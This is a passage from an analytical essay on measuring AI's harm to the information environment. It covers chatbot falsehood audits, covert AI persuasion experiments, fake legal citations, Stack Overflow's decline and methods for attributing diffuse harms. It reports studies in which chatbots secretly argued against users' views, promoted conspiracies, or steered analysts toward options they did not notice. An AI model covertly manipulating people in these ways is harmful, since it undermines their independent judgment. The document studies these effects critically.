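A page count gives every page the same weight, however many people read it. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. For the few hundred most central domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, the figure was 11.6 percent. If the central sites have more readers per page, AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read on the web than the overall figure of 24 percent suggests. But a survey of web pages leaves out what people read in chatbots.

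Much of the AI text may also be an improvement. In 2025, signs of AI assistance appeared in an estimated 72 percent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and in 37 percent of papers from countries where they are. Researchers writing in a second language may be using chatbots as cheap copy editors. Complaints from areas with less formal education contained slightly more AI text than complaints from other areas, so the tools may be helping people who find it hard to put a grievance in writing. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link so far between the amount of AI text online and the share of false claims.

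### Auditing chatbots for known falsehoods

Auditors can look for falsehood directly by asking chatbots about claims already known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs the best-known audit of this kind. Its staff keep a catalogue of false claims spreading online. For each audit they choose ten and put each one to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request that someone trying to spread it might make. They then record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer. One question, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, was whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a story that a Russian influence operation had invented.

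NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent in August 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28 percent for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

The near-doubling looks different once refusals are counted. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts, and a year later they declined none, according to a NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The results below assume that every answer that neither repeated the false claim nor declined the prompt debunked the claim.

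| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

So users became more likely to get a falsehood and also more likely to get a correction. Which change matters more depends on what people do after a refusal. The old chatbots were safer if people give up, but may have been worse if people go to a website that supports the claim. Some of NewsGuard's other reports count a refusal as a failure, including *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), which found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese. Those rates and the 35 percent therefore measure different things.

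Scores for individual chatbots are very imprecise. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in three of 30 answers (10 percent) and Gemini in five of 30 (16.67 percent). If the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 2 to 27 percent for Claude and from 6 to 35 percent for Gemini. The true uncertainty is larger because the answers come in groups of three about the same claim. The claims also change between audits, so a rise in a chatbot's score could mean only that the newer claims were harder to recognize as false.

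A deeper problem is that NewsGuard picks claims because they are false and spreading. This is sensible for a stress test, but it doesn't measure how often answers are wrong in ordinary use. If one question in 1,000 concerned such a claim, a 35 percent failure rate on those questions would add 35 false answers to every 100,000. The audit doesn't measure how many of the other 99,900 questions get a wrong answer.

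The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the 2025 audit, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), whose AI-generated summary states that chatbots "provide false or misleading information up to 40% of the time". The entry classifies the results as harm to communities. But the answers went to NewsGuard's own testers, who already knew that the claims were false. The audit is therefore evidence of a hazard, and showing harm would require evidence about real users.

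A different choice of questions can also give a more favorable result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the AI summaries at the top of some search engines' results warranted more caution. To estimate how often people get false answers, auditors would need a random sample of users' real questions, which only the companies have, and someone to check each answer.

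### When everything sounds alike

A web full of accurate pages could still be a poor place to check a fact if the pages all came from the same source. Suppose a reader checks claims on three websites, each of which supports a false claim 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will support a false claim 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three copied the same chatbot, they will all support it 20 percent of the time, and their agreement will make her more confident in it.

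To measure sameness, researchers usually start by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Diversity is then

diversity = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of texts

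Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. For texts at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the three similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.47, so diversity is 0.53.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) used embeddings to compare language models' answers to open-ended questions. It found that a model tends to repeat itself and, more surprisingly, that models from different companies give much the same answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. Asking a second chatbot may therefore add fewer new ideas than asking a second person.

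Text that people publish under their own names shows signs of the same thing. Liang and colleagues (2024) found that peer reviews were more alike where the estimated share of AI text was higher. This is only a correlation, and hurried reviewers might both use AI and write generic reviews. In biomedical papers, words typical of chatbots used to be much rarer in work from countries where English is not the main language, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared.

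That convergence in vocabulary may do no harm, since editors can no longer mark down a Korean paper for its English. Embeddings are meant to compare meaning, but topic and style also affect them, so a low diversity score does not show whether ideas have become more alike or only their wording. Sometimes it is also good for ideas to agree, as with answers about the safe dose of paracetamol.

Averages also hide the loss of information that matters to minorities, which is the loss that worries some philosophers most. In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) argues that machine learning tends to treat information as relevant only if it is statistically dominant, which he calls epistemic conformism. In his example, a girl begins to have feelings for other girls and searches online to understand those feelings. Most of what she finds reflects heterosexual perspectives or is sexualized,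 and her question goes unanswered. Miragoli holds that this wrongs her as someone trying to find something out.

Such a loss would barely change a diversity score. Suppose 99 of 100 pages are written from the majority's perspective, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the last page has nothing in common with them. Diversity is 0.216. If the last page disappears, diversity falls only to 0.2, although Irina has lost the one page that would have helped her. To measure this harm, researchers need to search for what particular minorities would look for and check whether it turns up.

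### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Levy emphasizes loss of trust, which is the hardest part of pollution to score because people may be right to trust less. Suppose people believe 80 percent of true news stories and 40 percent of false ones. After a year of warnings about deepfakes, they believe 70 percent of the true stories and 20 percent of the false. If they see equal numbers of both, their average trust has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, but they have become better at telling true from false. If they had instead ended up believing 60 percent of the true stories and 40 percent of the false, average trust would have fallen only to 50 percent, and they would be worse at telling the two apart. A survey that measured only trust in the news would wrongly rank the second outcome above the first.

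Researchers learn more by showing people something true and seeing what stops them from believing it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gets when public awareness of fakes makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fabricated. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

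Participants saw a report of a real scandal involving a politician, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different responses from him. In some, he called the story fake and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In others, he used the claim that it was fake to rally his supporters against his opponents. For comparison, some participants saw an apology or no response. Everyone then said how much they supported him. Because the scandals were real, any support he regained by calling the story fake came from deceiving people.

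Both kinds of false claim worked when the evidence was a written report, and they worked better than apologizing or keeping silent. They mostly failed when people had seen a video. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media, so a survey of media trust would not have detected the effect.

This is good evidence that the tactic can work, but weaker evidence that AI is to blame. Politicians called true stories fake long before chatbots existed, and the experiments did not compare a world with deepfakes to one without them. The result for video is the most likely to have changed, since people presumably believed the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, and the experiments predate current video generators. Repeating them every year with the same videos would show whether the protection is wearing off. A drop in belief would still need careful interpretation, because people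 who know how good fakes have become have a reason to doubt real videos.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most experiments on AI and belief, people argue with a chatbot, and AI is now extremely persuasive in that setting. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations and found AI reliably more persuasive. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI model limited to human writing speed and length.

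Pollution is supposed to be subtler than this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to everyday conditions, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

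Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The conclusion seems right for this kind of influence, though the headline figure is less reassuring than it looks. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,000 people, which makes an effect that small hard to distinguish from zero or from one twice as large. The average also includes people who hardly ever raised the topic, so it depends on both how often the chatbot had a chance to argue and how well it argued. A chatbot that people used for news might get many more chances.

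The direction of the arguments also matters. The chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents toward each other, whereas a propagandist would push everyone the same way. If the effect were still one percentage point, it would sway a million out of 100 million users. That would be an accumulative harm, large enough to decide a close vote but too small for any of the users to notice.

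Opinion is only an indicator, and perhaps a poor one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on behavior were not correlated with the effects on attitudes. The size of a change in opinion is therefore not a reliable guide to how much people's behavior will change. Participants in these experiments were also paid to pay attention, so the results may not apply to most voters.

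### Whether the fears are overstated

Sceptics can cite a good deal of this evidence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli observes that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world now has access to a superhuman persuader, but finds no evidence that it works outside studies. Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), also thinks it may be hard to turn AI's persuasiveness into real influence. Even Levy, who did much to develop the idea of epistemic pollution, doubts that false belief is as common as people fear. In *It’s Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), he argues that surveys and social media exaggerate how many people believe clearly false things, and that relatively few people believe anything widely considered bizarre.

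AI can also improve the information environment. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the chatbot gave them relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them, their belief fell by about 12 points, about as much as when it was told to persuade them. Their belief fell much less when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. If machines persuade mainly with facts, more machine-written text might leave people better informed.

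However, the "facts" don't have to be true to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the version arguing against the conspiracy had no consistent advantage. People rated the chatbot as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction undid the effect on beliefs. So chatbots don't inherently favor truth or falsehood, and much depends on the instructions that companies and users give them.

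A better reply to the sceptics is that they mostly look for the wrong effect. They ask whether AI makes people believe false things, and so far there is little evidence of that outside the laboratory. On Levy's account, the main damage is that people lose the means to tell whom to trust, which can happen to a population that believes few falsehoods. It was enough for the tobacco industry that smokers felt the experts disagreed, even if they didn't believe that cigarettes were safe. Researchers could test this reply. If it is right, people should get worse at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones as AI text spreads, and the decline should be steepest where they rely on cues that AI can copy easily, such as fluent prose. If repeated tests with true and false material found no decline over several years, the sceptics would have the stronger case.

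AI may also have more influence on experts than on voters. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent to help them evaluate a policy. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

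Neither option was wrong, so an audit for falsehoods would have found nothing. The trial was small, and analysts who have no strong view on a technical choice are easier to sway than voters with a political opinion. But if thousands of analysts consult the same model, their reports may agree because the model sways them all in the same direction. It is normally sensible to treat agreement among experts as a sign of truth, but a reader who did so here would be counting one source many times.

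## Measuring damage to shared institutions

Most readers rely on journals, courts, universities and other institutions to check experts' work, and those institutions can also get worse. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) use "institution" for the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, and "organization" for the particular courts and hospitals that act on them. Researchers can't count norms, so they have to measure what organizations do and infer the norms and values from that.

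A scientific journal, for example, has to process submissions, tell sound papers from unsound ones, attract volunteer reviewers and earn its readers' trust. It can get better at one while getting worse at another, so each needs its own indicator.

| Function | Possible indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cases | Time to a decision, or cases per reviewer | Reviewers can save time by checking less |
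| Sorting good claims from bad | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Attracting contributions | Number of contributors, and of newcomers who return | People may contribute less because there is less need |
| Earning trust | Whether people trust sound decisions more than unsound ones | Trust can outlast the performance that earned it |

### Manuscripts and bug reports

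Processing submissions at the journal Organization Science clearly takes more work than it did before ChatGPT, though the journal still seems to sort good papers from weak ones about as well. But a large increase in weak submissions can lower the quality of what a journal publishes even if its reviewers don't tire.

Suppose a hypothetical journal receives 100 sound papers and 400 unsound ones, and accepts 80 percent of the sound papers and 5 percent of the unsound. It publishes 80 sound papers and 20 unsound ones. If the number of unsound submissions then doubles to 800 and the reviewers are as accurate as before, the journal publishes 80 sound papers and 40 unsound ones. The unsound share of what it publishes rises from a fifth to a third, but its acceptance rate falls from 20 to 13 percent, which makes it look more selective.

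Planting errors in a paper is a better test of how well peer review sorts good work from bad. In a 1998 experiment, editors at the British Medical Journal put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who returned a review noticed two on average. Peer review was missing many flaws long before chatbots, so anyone who blames AI for a poor result today needs a baseline like this one.

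AI can also help reviewers. In 2025 the AI conference ICLR gave randomly chosen reviewers AI-written comments on their draft reviews, and 27 percent of those who received comments revised their drafts.

Open-source software projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, have a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Sorting is easier to measure here because maintainers can usually establish whether a reported flaw is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to confirm more than 15 percent of the reports they received. In 2025, amid a wave of false reports written with AI, they confirmed fewer than 5 percent. The number of reports they had to read to find one real flaw rose, on average, from fewer than seven to more than twenty. In January 2026 they announced that they would stop paying rewards for reports.

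Yet in the autumn of 2025 the same project fixed about fifty bugs from a list that a researcher had compiled with AI tools. The effect on the project depended on whether someone checked the AI output before sending it. The confirmed share also doesn't measure whether volunteers can keep up with correct reports. If AI tools find more real flaws than volunteers have time to fix, nearly every report will be correct, but the list of known, unfixed flaws will still grow.

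### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent such decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about such material. It records the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of invention and any penalty. One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 decision by a federal court in New York about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT.

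The total has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 as of June 4, 2026. The legal software company Vaquill reported 2,184 as of October 10, including 1,492 from the United States.

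A running total can only go up, so the rate of new entries is more informative. That rate nearly tripled, from about 1.8 a day in 2025 to 5.3 a day from late December to early June, then leveled off at 5.0 a day from then until October. Some of these entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

The actual problem could still be growing. As Charlotin explains in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It includes only cases that led to a decision, so nearly every entry is a fake that somebody caught. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 fakes one year and courts catch half of them, then lawyers file 2,000 the next year and courts catch a quarter. The database gains 500 entries each year, while the number of uncaught fakes triples from 500 to 1,500.

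The entries are better evidence of lost court time. Bloomberg Government reported that judges have complained that AI hallucinations distract from the merits of their cases. Specialized legal research tools only partly solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found these tools still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they look up documents before answering.

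To find out whether courts are getting worse at filtering out fake citations, researchers could draw random samples of filings and judgments from before and after 2022 and check every citation. A fake citation in a filing shows that a lawyer was careless, but it is much worse if a judge repeats it in a ruling, because other lawyers can then cite the ruling.

### The questions nobody posts

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, and anyone can read the answers. Users posted 207,169 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they posted 969 in September 2026.

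Even this simple count has caused confusion. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reported a monthly volume of about 300, probably because the month had only just begun. January's full total was 2,910, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). PPC Land's August figures put June 2026 at 1,076 questions, but Cornelißen's October figures put it at 1,705. Both come from the site's public database, which leaves out deleted questions, but deletions can't explain why the later count is higher. By either count, the site has lost about 99 percent of its monthly questions since 2014.

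The numbers had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so AI does not account for all of that loss. Many newcomers also found the site unwelcoming. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which met obstacles such as closure, a lack of response or unexplained negative scores.

### Difference-in-differences

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in similar groups that were affected less.

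The study had four comparison sites. Two were for university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Suppose posts on the comparison sites fell by 11 percent, an invented figure that roughly fits the published result. If Stack Overflow's posts would have fallen by the same percentage without ChatGPT, the site would have had about 53,400 a week. The actual 40,000 is 25 percent lower, which is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

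The researchers did this for every week at once, with the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The site effect allows for Stack Overflow being much bigger than the other sites, and the week effect for anything that moves all the sites together, such as Christmas. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate of β is −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means an average fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15 percent, over the six months. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

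The estimate of the average effect is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 24 percent. The estimate for questions alone was 10 percent, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The estimate assumes that Stack Overflow would have moved in parallel with the other sites if ChatGPT had never appeared. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers could only check that the sites had moved together beforehand and try other versions of the analysis. An earlier draft, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data going back to 2019 and gave each site its own trend, and the estimate barely changed, at 16 percent. The result also held without the Russian and Chinese sites, which might have distorted it because the start of the war in Ukraine is visible in the data and people in both countries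 could reach ChatGPT through private networks.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider their 25 percent estimate a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too. Such losses would indeed bias the estimate downward. But Stack Overflow was the only site in the treatment group, so the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened only there in those months.

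The method also stops working after mid-2023. By then good language models were available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so no unaffected sites remained. Anyone who studies a technology that reaches everybody will have the same problem.

For later years, the only baseline is the site's own past, which is cruder. The annual totals reported by PPC Land fell from 2.18 million questions in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8 percent a year. At that pace, the site would have had about 1.05 million questions in 2025, or about 820,000 at the faster pace of 2020 to 2022. The actual total was 108,981. The gap is so large that the choice of baseline hardly matters, and it would take an unusual coincidence for something other than AI to explain most of it.

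### What the public lost

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign in users' votes on post quality that chatbots had replaced only the dull questions, which would have made the fall in questions matter little. Posts by people with a history on the site fell by 15 to 22 percent relative to the comparison sites, while posts by first-time users fell by only 8 percent. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. However, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a sharp drop among new users. Nobody has resolved the disagreement, which matters because today's newcomers might be answering questions in five years.

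In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly to study the programming language Python. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first, while more complex knowledge persists.

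That is true of the share of questions that are advanced, but not of their number. The share rose, but the total fell so much that the site received fewer advanced questions. If the whole site followed the same pattern, it received about 16,000 of them in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, going by Cornelißen's monthly counts.

Whether this is a harm depends on what replaced the site. An executive at Stack Overflow, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says predictions of its demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is partly right, since roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still online, and a programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot has lost nothing that day. But that answer stays in a private conversation, where the next person with the same problem can't find it and nobody can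 correct it in public. The old archive also contains little about software that came out after people stopped posting. A useful indicator would be the number of public, corrected answers for tools released since 2023, compared with the number for similarly popular tools from a decade earlier.

### Damage from ordinary use

Stack Overflow's decline fits Hartzog and Silbey's argument unusually well. They argue that AI wears institutions down when people use it as its makers intend, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Perlman's summary in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026), they believe the damage comes from features built into the technology, so better governance would not fix it. He finds the argument provocative but thinks its method needs sharpening.

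Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways AI damages institutions. First, people hand over skilled work to AI, get less practice and lose their expertise. Second, automation removes the points at which somebody would have questioned a decision. For example, when an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient learns that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a computer error. Third, people who consult machines deal less with one another, so they lose the solidarity and the habit of arguing in good faith that institutions need.

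The evidence supports parts of this. Each programmer who asked ChatGPT instead of posting on Stack Overflow made a sensible choice, but together they stopped supplying a public good, the site's public questions and answers. An audit of ChatGPT's answers would not have detected this accumulative harm.

The claim about isolation has weaker support. Burtch and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT on activity at Reddit, a general discussion site, as *Beyond Code* (2025) also notes. People stopped asking each other programming questions but kept talking to each other online. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a survey in which 42 percent of people who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. That figure covers only bad work, so it doesn't measure how people feel about colleagues who use AI well.

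The court cases also count partly against Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that institutions will become rigid and lose the ability to adapt. So far many have adapted fairly fast. Judges penalize lawyers for invented citations, and at least one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The preprint server arXiv has capped submissions per author. These changes suggest that the institutions are not dying, though the changes have drawbacks. A cap also holds back honest authors who write a lot, and curl's decision to end rewards gives people less reason to look for real flaws.

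A bigger problem is that their argument about expertise seems to allow for no contrary evidence. They argue that people lose their skills when AI is right and have to clean up after it when it is wrong, so "either way, the institution is undermined". A testable version would be that organizations that use AI heavily get worse at catching planted errors over, say, five years, compared with similar organizations that use it less. If the heavy users improved, the claim would be wrong for that kind of organization.

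Any measure of damage would have to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they actually work now. Hartzog and Silbey admit that these have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and that slow, expensive institutions lose people's trust. A court that takes three years to hear a case is already failing at one of its functions, and software that cut the wait to one year could do a lot of good even if it made judges somewhat less attentive. Hartzog and Silbey mention proposals for using AI to make bureaucracies more transparent, but doubt that the necessary safeguards would survive pressure to save money and time. Their prediction is reasonable but not yet established by evidence.

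### Why national indices register so little

Established measures of democracy and the rule of law are one possible starting point for measuring damage to shared institutions. One of the best known comes from Varieties of Democracy, an academic project that asks experts to rate countries every year on questions such as how often the government complies with court rulings. For most questions, experts choose from about five ordered answers, and a statistical model combines their ratings.

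Such an index can register a coup or the takeover of a supreme court, but it can hardly register harms as small as invented citations. If AI made a country's courts worse by a twentieth of the distance between two adjacent answers, nearly every expert would choose the same answer as the year before. If the index did fall, it would be hard to tell why, because elections, wars and changes of government affect it too. Difference-in-differences would not help much, since most countries got chatbots at about the same time. A year of articles about AI destroying democracy could also lower the experts' ratings without any change in the courts.

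Surveys of trust can miss small changes because they sample too few people. Gallup asks about 1,000 Americans each year how much confidence they have in various institutions. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily move a result by four points from one year to the next. Reliably detecting a one-point change would take about 39,000 people each year. Even with that many people, AI's effect would be hard to isolate. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes in its discussion of Hartzog and Silbey that public trust in institutions has dropped in the polls year after year, so any effect of AI would be a small addition to a long decline with many causes.

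A steady result would not be reassuring either. If courts do start to miss more fake citations, people should trust them less.

### Good numbers and bad decisions

An institution can improve on its published indicators while it gets worse at its job. Smuha describes how this might happen in public administration. Officials increasingly decide welfare or tax cases with advice from AI systems. The advice is not binding, but when there is a large backlog, reviewing it thoroughly seems only to cause delay. Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge whether the advice is legally sound, so nobody is really accountable for the decision. Smuha counts this as societal harm because it weakens the rule of law.

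Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month and gets 50 of them (5 percent) wrong. Officials explain their reasons, and one in five of the people affected appeals, so there are 10 appeals. The office then adopts an AI system and decides 3,000 claims a month, getting 240 of them (8 percent) wrong. The reasons are now obscure, and only one in 24 of the people affected appeals, so there are still 10 appeals. The office can report that it works three times as fast and that appeals per decision have fallen by two-thirds.

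People can't contest errors they can't see, so an inspector would have to take a random sample of closed cases and decide each one again from the beginning, without looking at the AI system's advice.

Lost skill is even harder to see, because it does no harm until somebody needs the skill. Officials who approve a system's good advice for five years may no longer be able to recognize bad advice, but their record will be excellent until the system fails. The office could find out earlier by having them decide a few cases a month without the system and tracking their error rate.

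An institution's reputation also hides its decline for a while. Visitors may keep coming to Stack Overflow for its old answers long after people stop adding new ones, so a count of visits would look healthier than a count of new questions. Similarly, a journal's reputation rests on papers its reviewers checked years ago.

A journal's two reviewers would agree more if both pasted the manuscript into the same chatbot, even if both then missed the same planted error. Editors tend to take agreement between reviewers as a good sign.

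## Attributing diffuse harms to AI systems and adding them up

Programmers began to leave Stack Overflow in late 2022, and researchers could trace much of the decline to ChatGPT because it had few rivals at the time. Several companies now offer chatbots that answer programming questions well. If any one of these chatbots had never existed, its users would have gone to another, and Stack Overflow would still have lost them. So even a perfect measurement of the damage would not show how much of it to attribute to each system.

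### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes this kind of causation as a basic requirement for liability. Causation is hard to prove for AI, partly because bad outcomes typically come from a mix of human behavior, system failure and poor oversight.

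Suppose three chatbots are each good enough to draw away the members of an online forum, and the forum closes. As in other cases of overdetermination, no single chatbot passes the but-for test, because the other two would have closed the forum without it. Yet the forum would have survived if none of the three had existed. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called such events redundant causes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) lists pollution and economic loss among the real cases.

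The result also depends on which alternative an investigator compares the system with. If a chatbot that gives bad medical advice had never existed, its users might have got the same bad advice from a rival. But if it had given good advice, most of them would have kept using it and been better informed. The possibility that a rival would have done the same harm is therefore a better excuse for releasing a chatbot at all than for releasing one that was carelessly made.

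*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a more flexible definition of causation. It allows several events to form a cause together and lets an investigator hold some facts fixed while imagining a change in others. Removing all three chatbots is the smallest change that would have kept the forum open, so together they caused it to close. This is sensible, but it doesn't divide the responsibility among them.

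### The population attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with smoking, because they often can't tell which cases of lung cancer it caused. They can still estimate the share of all cases that would not have occurred if nobody had smoked. This share is the population attributable fraction. If p is the proportion of people exposed, and the relative risk, RR, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the rest, then

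attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose 40 percent of a country's adults get their news from chatbots, and this makes them 5 percent more likely to believe a certain false claim. The fraction of believers attributable to chatbots is 0.4 × 0.05 / (1 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 2 percent. Among a million adults, if 10 percent of those who don't use chatbots for news believe the claim, there are 60,000 believers who don't use chatbots for news and 42,000 who do. Without chatbots there would have been 100,000 believers instead of 102,000.

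The formula assumes that the exposure really causes the extra cases. It also assumes that exposed people would otherwise have had the same risk as everyone else, and *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that its validity is guaranteed only then. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, give a hypothetical example in which high blood pressure accounts for 20 percent of the cases of a disease. People with high blood pressure also exercise less, which raises their risk separately, and the formula gives 18.4 percent even with the correct relative risk. An alternative formula uses the proportion of *cases* who were exposed, here 60 percent:

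attributable fraction = proportion of cases exposed × (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 1.5, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.5, which is the correct 20 percent.

For AI, an error in the relative risk would usually matter more. If people who get their news from chatbots were already 5 percent more likely to believe the claim, the true relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. If the true relative risk is 1.10, the fraction is 3.8 percent. Few observational studies of beliefs could reliably distinguish these possibilities.

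Even a correct attributable fraction leaves out redundant cases. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man of a false claim on Monday, and his brother-in-law would have convinced him on Friday. The chatbot caused his belief, but the fraction doesn't include him because he would have believed the claim by the end of the week anyway. Gatto and Campbell point out that such redundancy can make a true cause look harmless. For the same reason, the attributable fraction for one company's chatbot may be close to zero while the fraction for all chatbots together is large. Researchers should therefore start with exposure to any chatbot and divide the total among companies afterwards.

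Chatbots account for 2,000 of the 42,000 believers who use them for news, or 4.8 percent. The probability that a chatbot caused a particular user's belief could be much higher, because the 2,000 don't include people like the man with the brother-in-law. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the share as this probability.

### The fraction of attributable risk

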